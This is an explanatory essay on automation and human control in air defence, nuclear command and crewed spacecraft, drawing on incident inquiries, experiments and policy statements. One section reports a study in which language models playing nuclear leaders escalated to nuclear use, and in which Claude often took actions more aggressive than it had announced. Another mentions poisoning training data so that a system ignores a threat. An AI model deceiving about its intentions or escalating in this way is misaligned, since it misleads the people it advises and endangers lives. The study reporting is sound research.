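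*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* cites the shootdowns as cases in which that bias was implicated. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, describe a wider series of human and machine failures, in which a habit of relying on automatic settings made the software's error worse. Their account fits the inquiries' findings better, because a more sceptical crew would still have had no transponder signal, poor communications and very little time.

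### The Vincennes

On 3 July 1988, the US cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats, and its crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter about to attack. They shot it down only seven minutes after it took off.

The ship's combat system, Aegis, was also rule-based, and its data were largely correct. Its recordings show that the airliner was climbing steadily and transmitting a civilian code. But crew members reported it descending towards the ship. One had also linked the airliner to a military code, which probably came from another aircraft at the airport the airliner had left. The Navy's inquiry concluded that, under stress, crew members had unconsciously distorted the data to fit the attack they expected.

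*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) presents this as a case of people rejecting a correct machine, and states that Aegis had identified the aircraft as an airliner. The recordings support only the claim that Aegis had data pointing to an airliner. The crew had to draw the conclusion themselves. The display made this harder because it gave the altitude as a number without showing whether it was rising or falling, so an operator had to compare successive readings in the middle of a battle.

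The Patriot crew needed to doubt their software, and the crew of the Vincennes needed to pay closer attention to theirs. Telling all crews to trust machines more, or less, would have helped one of these crews and harmed the other.

### Experiments on trust in military AI

Horowitz and Kahn tested how people respond to advice on a similar task. About 9,000 adults in nine countries used the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own forces or the enemy's. After five practice rounds, each person identified ten aircraft, with 7 or 10 seconds for each. In most rounds they then received a recommendation from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst" and could change their answer. The researchers described the algorithm or analyst as either extensively tested or still in testing, and decided at random whether the recommendation was right.

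People changed their answers 23 per cent of the time. When the advice came from AI, the estimated rate was 20 per cent for those with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25 per cent for those in the middle and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that people who know a little about AI are the most likely to rely on it too much. But their measure also counts changes from a wrong answer to a right one, so a higher rate is not necessarily worse.

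Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and separated good changes of answer from bad ones. They compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier study. After adjusting for differences such as practice-round scores, they estimated that wrong AI advice misled the cadets 8.3 per cent of the time and the comparison group 18.2 per cent. The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when they read that the adviser was well tested, while the comparison group changed theirs at nearly the same rate either way.

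This suggests that military training can help, but the study cannot establish that it does. The cadets took the test in 2025 and the others in 2022. The cadets were also far better at the task. They got 77 per cent of practice answers right, while the others got 52 per cent, barely better than guessing. A statistical adjustment may not fully account for such a large difference.

The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of trials, but this figure probably exaggerates their distrust. Kahn and colleagues write that they counted only cases where the AI contradicted the person's first answer. However, the comparison group's 1,592 trials are close to the total number of easier rounds with AI advice (702 people × 5 rounds × 4/9 = 1,560), so the count seems to include people who already agreed with the AI and had nothing to change.

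An experiment for an undergraduate thesis came closer to Petrov's situation. In it, 113 people faced five imaginary crises between the United States and North Korea. In each crisis, they saw 25 warning indicators and had 1 minute 45 seconds to decide whether to launch a pre-emptive nuclear strike. Some also saw a risk assessment that supposedly came from an AI. After each of the first four crises, participants learned whether North Korea had attacked. In the fifth, the indicators suggested a low risk, but the assessment put the chance of an attack at 67 per cent and recommended a strike.

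| Group | Share who launched in the fifth crisis |
|---|---|
| No AI | 8.8% |
| AI that had been reliable in all four earlier crises | 31.4% |
| AI that had made one obvious error earlier | 9.1% |

Four good predictions made people more than three times as likely to launch, and one visible error removed the effect. The percentages fit small groups of 34, 35 and 44 people, so the main difference would be between 3 people launching and 11. Most participants had no relevant expertise. No group received the same advice from a human, so the effect may not be specific to AI.

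The result still supports showing operators a machine's failures during training. But the AI was wrong in the final crisis, so the result does not show whether people who had seen an error would also dismiss a correct warning. Brown had the same concern in 1980, when he told Carter that repeated false alarms must not lead people to ignore a real one.

### AI in American missile warning

Little is publicly known about how the United States uses AI in its warning systems. Many details are classified, so Saltini and colleagues inferred most of the specific uses they describe from official statements and technical documents. They report that in 2025 General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, called AI central to modernising nuclear command and control. He wanted to use it to process data, share information with allies and support decisions, and said that people would keep the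 final authority over nuclear use.

They expect AI to combine data from different sensors, which could reduce false alarms and confirm real threats sooner. A model that recognised sunlight on clouds, for example, might have prevented the false alarm of 1983. But combining the data can remove the independence that makes a second sensor valuable. If one model interprets both the satellite and the radar readings, an error in that model can affect both. Officers would then see a single confident assessment instead of two separate pieces of evidence.

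During the false alarms of 1980, officers recognised the error because they could compare the computer's missile count with the indicators for each sensor. As a safeguard, a new system could send those indicators to officers without passing them through the AI model. Officers would also need time to look at them, so they should use any minutes that AI saves to check the warning rather than to decide earlier.

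### Golden Dome

Golden Dome is a planned defence of the United States against missile attack, which President Trump ordered in January 2025. It is meant to include interceptors in space that could destroy missiles soon after launch. Much of the design is secret, including how far AI would control it, but people could do little in each engagement because there would be so little time. A long-range missile's engines burn for about three to five minutes, and in that time the system would have to detect the launch, calculate the missile's path, choose an interceptor and get it to the target.

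Software would have to do most of this, whether or not it used machine learning. People could approve the rules in advance and perhaps stop an engagement, but they could hardly examine each target. That may be acceptable for a defensive weapon, because an interceptor fired at a false target does far less harm than a nuclear missile fired in retaliation. But the interceptor could still destroy a rocket on its way to orbit, or another country could mistake it for the start of an attack.

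### What US policy requires

The Pentagon's rules for autonomous weapons are in Directive 3000.09, and Kahn and colleagues still cited the 2023 version as national policy in May 2026. The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", which does not mean that a person must approve every shot. It does not specify what level is appropriate, so the level can differ between weapons and situations.

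It does set requirements for design and testing. Developers must test weapons under realistic conditions, and trained operators must be able to understand the controls and see what the system is doing. A weapon must also keep its attacks within the time, area and other limits that its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or request operator input before continuing. This handoff rule depends on the machine detecting that it has reached a limit. The Patriot software had no trigger to request help with the Tornado, because the aircraft met its criteria for a missile.

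Senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use. The directive exempts some systems that defend bases or ships against sudden or massed attacks while an operator supervises them and can intervene. Patriot and Aegis have this kind of role. The reason for the exemption is that people under attack could die waiting for approval, but it covers the situations in which a supervisor has the least time to notice a mistake.

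## What keeps nuclear decisions human when AI gives the advice?

In the United States, only the president can order the use of nuclear weapons. But the president has to rely on a briefing, and software can influence everything in it. Suppose the briefing puts the chance of an attack at 90 per cent, lists three possible responses and leaves six minutes to choose. If software produced the estimate, the list and the deadline, the president still makes the decision but has little basis for disagreeing with the briefing.

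Shanahan (2025), a retired US Air Force general, argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that promises to keep the launch decision human overlook how AI can affect nuclear decisions from outside the nuclear command system. The Air Force alone owns more than 100 systems used for nuclear command, and many ordinary sensors, networks and intelligence tools feed information to them. An analyst might use a language model to summarise reports of enemy troop movements. The summary could then shape a wider assessment that reaches nuclear planners with no note of where the summary came from.

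In September 2025, Shanahan saw no evidence that any nuclear-armed state intended to build AI directly into its command systems. But he also quotes General Cotton of US Strategic Command, who told the Senate that his command would use AI "to enable and accelerate decision-making". The two statements are compatible only if "directly" is read narrowly, for example as giving AI a part in the launch procedure.

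### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. One state had better technology and more warheads, and the other had a larger army. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

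In each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. They chose from 30 described options. Payne had scored these from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war, but the models could not see the scores. Nuclear-level actions carried a 5 to 15 per cent risk of an accident, which replaced the chosen action with a more extreme one. Only the side that had the accident knew the action was unintended.

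In 95 per cent of the games, at least one side reached the level of tactical (battlefield) nuclear use. In 76 per cent, at least one side threatened a strategic nuclear attack. The 95 per cent figure may overstate actual use, because it covers every action that scored 450 or more, and some of the higher options were only threats. The 95% in the headline of King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) is a different result, the share of games in which both sides made nuclear signals such as alerts.

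| Model | Reached tactical level | Threatened strategic attack | Reached all-out war | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |

The percentages rest on few cases. They are consistent with each model appearing 14 times, so 7 per cent is a single appearance. Gemini was the only model that chose all-out war deliberately. GPT-5.2 reached it twice because accidents escalated its less extreme choices.

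GPT-5.2's median peak escalation score was 175 in scenarios without a deadline and 900 in scenarios with one. A developer who tested it only without deadlines would have judged it restrained, but a real missile warning always comes with a deadline. Payne acknowledges that the deadlines were tied to particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the difference.

Eight of the options were concessions, from a minimal one to complete surrender, and no model chose any of them, even when it was losing. The mildest action any model took was to return to the starting position, which made up about 7 per cent of choices.

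### Forecasts that failed under pressure

In games without a deadline, Claude's predictions of its opponents' next actions were off by an average of 85 points, GPT-5.2's by 97 and Gemini's by 149. GPT-5.2 tended to predict more restraint than its opponents showed. Claude exploited this kind of error. It usually did what it had announced when the action was mild, but 70 per cent of its mid-level actions and 60 per cent of its high-level ones were more aggressive than announced. Its opponents had access to the record of earlier turns, which showed this pattern, but did not adapt to it.

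The worst errors came near deadlines. In one 12-turn game, Claude was close to victory on turn 11. GPT-5.2 had earlier made a nuclear threat without carrying it out, which Claude took as a sign of weakening resolve. Claude predicted a nuclear demonstration, but GPT-5.2 threatened a strategic attack and won.

In another game, Gemini noted that GPT-5.2's empty threats might be hiding preparations for a strategic strike, but predicted only a nuclear threat. GPT-5.2 chose a "final nuclear warning", which an accident turned into all-out war that same turn. Gemini's forecast was therefore better than the outcome suggests, although Payne treats it as a failure to act on a danger the model had identified.

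In a clearer example, Claude was playing a game against itself when it wrote that it might be "under-weighing the risks of continued escalation", then threatened a strategic nuclear attack in the same turn. A leader who read such a caveat from an AI adviser might wrongly assume that the recommendation already allowed for the risk.

### From simulated leaders to real advisers

No person took part in these games. The models commanded states instead of advising anyone, and they could not pass a decision to a human. So the results cannot show how often a leader would follow a model's advice, or whether a model would ask for help when it should.

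The rules also rewarded escalation. The side that took the more extreme action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two scores, and a large enough lead won the game. Nuclear combat destroyed forces on both sides, but a model could still win after starting an all-out nuclear war if its opponent did not choose the same action that turn. A real leader would also weigh the destruction of cities. Some of the aggression may therefore come from models playing to win a game, and they might advise a government differently.

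The games are better evidence that a model's recommendations can change with how a crisis is presented. They also show large differences between models in the same role, so a government's choice of supplier could affect the advice its leaders receive.

Earlier studies had similar results. Payne cites Rivera and colleagues (2024), who found that several language models tended to escalate simpler simulated conflicts. He also cites Lamparth and colleagues (2024), who gave language models and national security experts a scenario about a crisis between the United States and China. The models were more aggressive than the experts and highly sensitive to how the scenario was framed. This comparison with people is useful because Payne's games did not include one.

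These results may not apply to current models. Newer versions have replaced the three Payne tested, as he expected they soon would, and his published results do not cover them. He wrote in February 2026 that some follow-up work was already under way. He also cautions that 21 games are too few for firm statistical conclusions.

### What governments have promised

Several governments have promised to keep people in control of nuclear weapons, but their promises cover different parts of the process.

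| Source | Key words | What they cover |
|---|---|---|
| France, the UK and the US (2022) | "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" | Advice, decision and execution |
| Biden and Xi (2024) | "the decision to use nuclear weapons" | The decision |
| UN General Assembly (2025) | "command, control and communications systems of nuclear weapons" | The command system |
| Trump and Xi (2026), as described by Bessent | "major military actions" | Large military operations of any kind |

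The 2022 statement is the most relevant to AI advice because it includes the word "informing", although it does not mention AI. Shanahan reports that a draft of a later US declaration on military AI contained similar language, but that the final version does not mention nuclear weapons.

On 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Taken literally, that wording would allow software to select all the evidence and draft every option, as long as a person made the choice.

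Resolution 80/23, the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), goes further by calling for human control and oversight of the whole command system. It is not legally binding, but it urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies stating that systems with AI "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". Its preamble lists automation bias, distorted information and shorter decision times among the dangers. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, describes the resolution as the Assembly's first attempt to address these risks.

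The Assembly adopted it on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. No nuclear-armed state voted for it. The United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, Israel and North Korea voted against, along with Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. China, India and Pakistan abstained.

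Their votes do not mean they want machines to launch nuclear weapons. Mennesson and Harjani (2026) summarise several states' reasons in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus*. France, the United Kingdom and the United States objected that the text left out the possible benefits of AI for nuclear command, and China's reasoning was similar. Russia wanted the nuclear powers to discuss the matter among themselves first. Pakistan argued that the text did not cover risks outside command systems, or differences in how states run those systems and what they disclose about them.

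President Donald Trump and Xi reached a broader but vaguer understanding in Shenzhen in November 2026. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports how Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described it to CNBC the day after the meeting. Bessent called AI "SI", for "super intelligence", the administration's preferred term, and said the two presidents had agreed that it "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions" and that no major operation should begin "without a human being involved".

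Bessent did not mention nuclear weapons, though nuclear war would surely count as a major military action. "Involved" is also weaker than "control", since someone who approves a recommendation without examining it is still involved. His remarks are one government's account of a conversation, so they do not establish the exact terms Xi agreed to.

Trump, Xi and President Vladimir Putin of Russia also issued a joint declaration in Shenzhen on 19 November. They reaffirm in the text, published in Global Times' *Full text* (2026), that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", and promise a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation, but set no date for it. The declaration also covers reform of the United Nations, fuel supplies and the International Criminal Court, but does not mention AI or human control of nuclear weapons.

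### The case for keeping AI out

Su, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, note that the shortage of data on real nuclear crises pushes developers towards language models, which may not give sound advice in a fast-moving crisis. A system may also do well in simulations but fail in reality. Mennesson and Harjani add that an enemy could corrupt the training data so that a system ignores a particular threat, and the owner might not discover this until a crisis.

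Shanahan warns that errors can spread between connected systems, and that no existing simulation captures the whole of nuclear command during a crisis. The case for excluding AI is therefore that nobody can measure the chance of a catastrophic error in advance or undo one afterwards. On this view, even a system that seemed more accurate than people on average would not be worth the risk.

A ban would be hard to apply, however, because AI can influence nuclear decisions through ordinary intelligence work. It would also leave in place older software and human routines that have caused serious errors, including the false alarms of 1979 and 1980. Shanahan does not call for a complete ban. He wants detailed studies of where AI could influence nuclear decisions, followed by prohibitions where the risks prove too great. He sees clear value and little risk in uses such as weapon safety.

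### The case for better warning and more time

Supporters of AI in warning systems can argue that people already make these judgements with too little information and time. Su and colleagues describe how AI could process sensor data faster and detect an attack or unusual activity sooner. A president with only 3 minutes to decide would have more than twice as long if this saved 4 minutes.

Better warning could also make governments less afraid of missing a real attack. A government with that fear may plan to launch as soon as it detects incoming missiles, which makes a false alarm much more dangerous. If it trusted its sensors to detect a real attack, it might feel less need for such a plan.

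The main difficulty is that leaders might not keep the time saved. Military planners could use it to prepare a faster response, and rivals could react by speeding up theirs. Cotton's phrase "accelerate decision-making" could mean giving the president more time to think or expecting an answer sooner.

AI could also make a first strike more tempting. Shanahan warns that it might let a state track its rival's missile submarines and mobile launchers, the weapons most likely to survive an attack. A government that expected to lose these weapons would have a reason to use them early. Shanahan thinks the dangers of much faster decisions or less human involvement probably outweigh the benefits.

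### The case that automation makes threats work

A nuclear threat against another nuclear power is hard to believe, because carrying it out would provoke devastating retaliation. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, argue that automation could make such a threat more believable by taking the final choice away from a leader who might back down. They present this as a danger, not a policy they support.

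The logic fits into a simple inequality. Let B be the benefit a country expects from defying the threat, D the damage of a nuclear attack and q the chance it assigns to the threat being real. It should back down if

qD > B

If D is 100 times B, the country should back down once q exceeds 1 per cent. A leader's threat would fail if the country believed q was 0.5 per cent, but it would succeed if an automated system raised q to 5 per cent.

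Schwartz and Horowitz tested the effect of automating a nuclear threat in a survey of British members of parliament and the public. In the scenario, Russia had invaded Estonia and threatened NATO countries with a nuclear attack if they came to Estonia's aid. Respondents found the threat more credible and were more willing to back down when Russia had automated it. Answers to an imaginary scenario may not predict what a government would do, but the result shows why a state might be tempted to automate its nuclear threats.

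The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, to ensure retaliation even if an attack killed its leaders. If the system detected a nuclear attack and could not contact the leadership, it would pass launch authority to a lower-level officer. Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin have argued that the United States needs a similar system to deter attacks. Supporters of such a system could add that leaders who are certain their country can retaliate have less reason to launch on an unconfirmed warning.

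These benefits conflict with human control. If an official can stop an automated attack, the threat is only as credible as that official's willingness to let it proceed. Removing the official's ability to stop it makes the threat more convincing, but also removes the last chance to correct an error, so a false alarm can start a nuclear war. If the system has a chance e of launching by mistake, it adds an expected harm of at least eD, because the country that built it would probably suffer retaliation as well.

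### Giving "human control" a practical meaning

Su and colleagues note that states may mean different things by human control, such as a person in the loop, on the loop or in some other position. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) calls for agreements that turn the broad principle of human control into operational safeguards. Four measures would make that principle more specific.

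AI tools that analyse information should have no connection through which they could send or alter a launch order. Their advice also has to be kept distinct from human analysis, since a president can receive an AI's conclusion through a human briefer. Shanahan wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. A briefing could then state, for example, that a model had identified the launchers in a satellite image and that two analysts had checked the image without seeing the model's answer.

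Officials should treat a warning as confirmed only when it is supported by a second source that does not rely on the same model, data or sensors. AI advice should be checked independently too. A small team that prepared its own options without AI could reveal choices the software had left out, such as waiting.

Governments could set a minimum decision time, ruling out any launch order until leaders have had a fixed period to question the evidence. Ten minutes might be possible for missiles launched from Russia, but not for one fired from a nearby submarine. A longer minimum is realistic only if enough weapons and commanders would survive an attack to retaliate later. AI that could find submarines would make their survival less certain, and so make a minimum decision time harder to guarantee.

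Leaders and their staff should practise with systems that mix sound recommendations with confident but false ones. Payne's results suggest repeating the exercises with and without a deadline, because a model may recommend something quite different when time is short. A president would need to take part too, since training officers does not prepare the president to question a briefing.

### Why rivals cannot easily check

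Satellite photographs can show a missile silo but not what software a command centre is running. Foreign inspectors would need access to some of a country's most secret networks to verify separation. What they learned could help their own government attack those networks, and the inspected country could reconnect the systems after they left. Independent confirmation raises the same problem, because inspectors would have to trace which models and data produced each warning.

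A minimum decision time is even harder to verify. Outsiders could watch an exercise in which leaders waited ten minutes, but they could not be sure that leaders would follow the rule in a real crisis. Governments could demonstrate training most easily, for instance by inviting foreign observers, but few would want rivals to learn how often false advice had misled their commanders.

If automation makes threats more credible, a government could also gain by leaving its rivals unsure whether its retaliation is automatic. Yet Shanahan warns that the belief that a state is reducing human oversight could be destabilising, even if it is false.

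The political conditions for formal verification are poor. New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in February 2026. China has little reason to accept limits while it has more than 600 warheads and the United States and Russia have more than 5,000 each, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin end historic summit* (2026).

Su and colleagues recommend starting with modest steps. Nuclear-armed states could tell each other which uses of AI they would find most destabilising and which nuclear functions they intend to keep under human oversight. The dialogue promised in Shenzhen could cover both. Governments can adopt most of these measures without waiting for an agreement. A country that labels AI-generated assessments, checks warnings independently and trains its leaders to question them is less likely to start a nuclear war by mistake, even if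 its rivals do none of this.

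## Who should have control of a crewed spacecraft?

Astronauts can read their own instruments and often take the controls themselves, whereas a president who doubts a nuclear warning has to rely on what others report. Astronauts share control of the spacecraft with onboard software and flight controllers on Earth. Software reacts fastest, and the crew can sometimes see things that no sensor measures. Flight controllers have more data and more specialists, but they need a working radio link. All the flight software in the accidents and emergencies below followed written rules.

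### NASA's rules on automation

Before NASA lets a crew fly in a vehicle, it must certify the vehicle as human-rated. The technical standard for this certification (NASA, 2023) requires that the crew be able to override high-level automation, such as an automatic abort or a change of flight mode, as long as switching to manual control would not itself cause a catastrophe.

The crew must also be able to steer the spacecraft along any path its flight control system can fly, not just choose from paths the computer has calculated. Ideally, they would have a separate control system that bypasses the faulty one. The standard makes an exception for roughly the first 100,000 feet of a launch, because the rocket must follow such a narrow path to avoid breaking up that a pilot could only copy the computer's guidance.

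The vehicle must also be able to keep its crew alive without contact with Earth. NASA calls this "autonomous" operation, but the word refers only to independence from Earth, so a crew who did everything by hand could in principle satisfy the definition. *HR-39*, a page of NASA's software handbook, states that the vehicle must also be able to make itself safe even if the crew are absent or incapacitated.

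These requirements conflict. The software needs authority over everything that keeps the crew alive so that it can save them if they are unconscious, but a conscious crew need to be able to take that authority away if the software is faulty. A confused crew could then switch off the protection that would have saved them, much as the Tupolev's pilots at Überlingen descended despite a correct command from TCAS. Software cannot easily distinguish a crew who are making a mistake from a crew who have noticed something it has no sensor for. The more reliably the software flies by itself, the less practice the crew get for when they need to take over.

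NASA resolves much of this conflict by considering how quickly a fault would do harm. During launch, the vehicle must start an abort automatically when it detects an imminent catastrophic failure, because people would react too slowly. The crew and ground controllers must also be able to start one, since they will probably have more data than the automatic system. The crew's judgement counts for more in slower emergencies.

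### Soyuz MS-10: an escape without an order

On 11 October 2018, a Soyuz rocket took off from Kazakhstan carrying Aleksey Ovchinin and Nick Hague. About two minutes later, one of its four side boosters failed to separate cleanly and struck the rocket's core. Workers had bent a sensor during assembly, so a valve that should have opened to push the booster clear stayed shut. The escape system detected the failure and, without a command from the crew or the ground, fired motors that pulled the capsule away. The two men landed by parachute about 20 minutes after launch, unhurt.

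An earlier Soyuz escape shows what can happen when people have to give that command. In September 1983, a fire on the launch pad burned through the escape system's cables, and the crew could not fire the system themselves. Two controllers had to send the command together by radio. The capsule left only seconds before the rocket exploded.

A false alarm in an automatic escape system would end the mission and put the crew through a violent acceleration and an emergency landing. But a crew who waited to check a real alarm might die, so designers have good reason to accept some needless escapes. The harm from the delay outweighs the benefit of the crew's better judgement, as it did for the rocket crew in the cost rule.

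### Progress and Mir: manual control without measurements

On 25 June 1997, Vasily Tsibliyev was steering an uncrewed Progress cargo ship towards the Russian space station Mir, using hand controllers and a video screen inside the station. Russian space officials wanted to find out whether crews could dock these ships by hand, which would reduce reliance on an expensive automatic system built in Ukraine. They had switched off that system's radar for the test because they suspected it had disturbed the video picture during an earlier attempt.

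Tsibliyev therefore had to judge distance and speed from the size of Mir in the picture, where the station was hard to make out against the clouds below. His crewmates searched for the ship through the windows to measure its distance with a hand-held rangefinder, but they did not see it until it was very close. It was moving too fast to stop and hit the Spektr module, puncturing the hull. Air began to escape. The crew cut the cables that ran through the module's hatch and sealed it off in time to save the station.

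The collision is a poor argument against manual control in general, because switching off the radar also removed measurements the pilot needed. NASA now warns that crews cannot steer safely without displays, instruments, windows or some other way to follow what the vehicle is doing. Its standard also requires that a crew be able to command an approaching uncrewed vehicle to stop, continue or back away. Giving these commands is much less demanding than steering the vehicle, but the crew still has to recognise in time that something is wrong.

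### Starliner: control changes hands three times

Five thrusters failed on Boeing's Starliner capsule as it approached the International Space Station on 6 June 2024, on its first flight with a crew. According to The Space Review's *We failed them* (2026), the capsule could no longer fully control its movement in three directions and its rotation about three axes. It could not move forward at all, and it had less control over where its nose pointed.

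The table shows how control passed between the software, the crew and the ground. It draws partly on post-flight interviews with the commander, Butch Wilmore.

| What happened | Who acted |
|---|---|
| Software detected that thrusters were performing badly and stopped using them | Software |
| Wilmore steered by hand to keep the capsule steady near the station | Crew |
| Controllers told him to take his hands off the controls, then reset the thrusters and test-fired them | Ground |
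| With four thrusters working again, the capsule docked automatically | Software |

Wilmore's flying gained time, but no pilot could have restored the missing forward thrust. The controllers restored it by reversing the software's decision to stop using the thrusters. The software had correctly detected that the thrusters were performing badly, but the controllers correctly judged that some would work again after a reset. Without the radio link, the two astronauts would have had to work this out themselves while one of them was flying.

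Wilmore has said that the capsule was by then past the point where the flight rules called for leaving. But the investigators whose report NASA released in February 2026 praised the decision to dock. They concluded that backing away for another attempt, or returning to Earth at once, could have worsened the thruster problems and put the crew in greater danger. A computer that strictly enforced the rules might therefore have made the more dangerous choice.

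The investigators criticised what happened before and after the approach. Thrusters had also failed on both earlier uncrewed test flights, and tests before the first flight had shown that heat might push them beyond their approved limits. NASA accepted the risk without solving the problem. The investigators identified three root causes, all organisational. NASA had supervised the early design too loosely, Boeing had not integrated the vehicle's systems properly, and NASA had accepted more risk because it wanted two companies that could carry crews. The crew and controllers had saved the flight from a fault that NASA and Boeing should have dealt with before launch. NASA classified the flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category.

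NASA then had weeks to decide whether the crew should come home in Starliner, but more time did not guarantee better judgement. Engineers told the investigators that they still lacked time to study the data. Some felt they had to prove the capsule unsafe, when Boeing should have had to prove it safe. NASA eventually brought Starliner back empty, and another thruster failed on the way down. That left a single thruster for one axis of control, and losing that one too would have killed anyone on board. Wilmore and his crewmate, Suni Williams, flew home in SpaceX's Crew Dragon in March 2025, according to NASA OIG, the agency's inspector general. Automation protected them because it allowed Starliner to return without a crew.

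### What the Apollo landings show

NASA plans to land astronauts on the Moon in 2028. According to The Space Review, its auditors have argued for manual control by pointing out that Apollo crews used manual controls in all six landings, from 1969 to 1972.

On Apollo 11, the computer was guiding the lander towards a crater surrounded by boulders. Neil Armstrong saw this through the window, took over a few hundred feet above the ground and flew on to a smoother spot. The computer had no sensor that could detect boulders, so Armstrong had to recognise the problem and decide to take over himself.

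Even in a "manual" landing, the computer did part of the flying. The commander chose where to land and how fast to descend. He tilted the lander with a hand controller and changed its rate of descent with a switch, and the computer adjusted the engine to hold that rate.

The six landings prove that skilled crews could control the landing, but they don't show how often the computer would have crashed the lander, because no Apollo crew let it land by itself. A modern lander could carry sensors that map slopes and boulders, which would remove the weakness Armstrong corrected. Even so, a computer cannot alert the crew to a danger it does not detect, and a person with a separate view of the ground may detect it.

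### The dispute over the Starship lander

SpaceX is building a lunar version of Starship for NASA. In March 2026, NASA's inspector general reported that NASA and SpaceX disagree about whether the company's landing plan meets NASA's requirement for manual control. NASA's tracking of this risk "indicates a worsening trend", according to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA IG Applauds NASA Contracting for Artemis HLS* (2026). ArcaMax quotes the auditors as saying the disagreement is about the "intent" of the requirement. This suggests that SpaceX would give the crew some control, but less than NASA intended.

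The auditors also worried that automation might become the only way to land if NASA and SpaceX did not agree before the critical design review, the point at which a design is largely settled. Changing the design later could delay the mission, and the auditors thought this made SpaceX more likely to ask NASA to waive the requirement.

SpaceX does not appear to have published its reasons for relying on automation in the Starship lander. It has described Crew Dragon as a fully autonomous spacecraft that astronauts and mission control can also monitor and control, which suggests the same approach. Its experience also supports relying on automation, since its Falcon rocket boosters have landed hundreds of times without a pilot.

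The landing site is another argument for automation. Slopes near the Moon's south pole reach 20 degrees, while NASA requires the lander to tolerate only 8, according to Spaceflight Now's *NASA inspector general assesses agency’s management of moon lander risk*. Starship is 171 feet tall and could tip over. Good sensors might judge the slopes better than a crew doing it by eye from more than 100 feet above the ground, in low sunlight and long shadows.

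But the boosters' record is only partly relevant. They use navigation satellites to land on flat, prepared surfaces at known positions. A lunar lander has to find safe ground on terrain that nobody has visited, and its engines may throw up dust that hides the surface. Its sensor system could classify a shadow as level ground with high confidence, and a crew might catch that error.

During most of the descent, a lander can stop descending and climb back to orbit, which is close to a safe default. NASA aims to have this option throughout the descent. A lander that has tipped over on the surface can't return to orbit, and Spaceflight Now reports that NASA would have no way to rescue the crew. Manual control therefore matters most in the last seconds before touchdown, when a person has the least time to take over.

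### Why Crew Dragon's flight record mattered

NASA had already waived its manual control requirement for Crew Dragon. Lega Nerd's *La NASA e SpaceX litigano sui controlli manuali di Starship* (2026) describes a compromise in which astronauts can still steer the capsule through its touchscreens. But every Crew Dragon docking with the station has been automatic, according to ArcaMax.

The auditors accept that Dragon flew cargo to the station for years before it carried a crew, and that Starship will not. To see why this matters, suppose that a crew with manual control would save half of the landings that the software would crash, but would crash 2 in every 1,000 that the software would land safely.

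| Landings the software would crash | Crews saved per 1,000 landings | Crews lost per 1,000 landings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 5 | 2 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.5 | 2 |

Manual control saves lives in the first row and causes more deaths in the second, although the crew are equally skilled in both. An override is therefore most valuable when the software is unreliable, and a waiver makes sense only if there is good evidence that the software is reliable. The figure of 1 in 100 is not absurd for a new lander, since NASA's threshold for the risk of losing a crew during lunar operations is 1 in 40, counting all causes.

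The first version of Dragon's cargo ship flew close to the space station, where astronauts caught it with a robotic arm. Its flights tested the approach many times but never tested docking. Crew Dragon had docked automatically only once before it carried astronauts.

There will be even less evidence for Starship. SpaceX must first land one on the Moon without a crew, but SpacePolicyOnline reports that this vehicle can leave out the life-support system, airlocks and elevator, so it will not weigh the same as the crewed version. A successful landing would also test only the automatic system, not whether a crew would recognise a bad landing site in time or fly safely to a better one.

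*Crewed Deep Space Systems Human Rating Certification Requirements and Standards* (Bayt, 2024) sets out NASA's rules for vehicles that travel beyond low Earth orbit, apart from its own Orion capsule and the rocket that launches it. The head of exploration must endorse any waiver of these rules, and the heads of safety, engineering and health must agree to it. The director of the Johnson Space Center, who accepts the risk on the crew's behalf, must also agree. These approvals make it harder for a manager under pressure to give up manual control to meet a launch date. They are not a complete protection, since NASA's leaders also accepted the thruster risk on Starliner.

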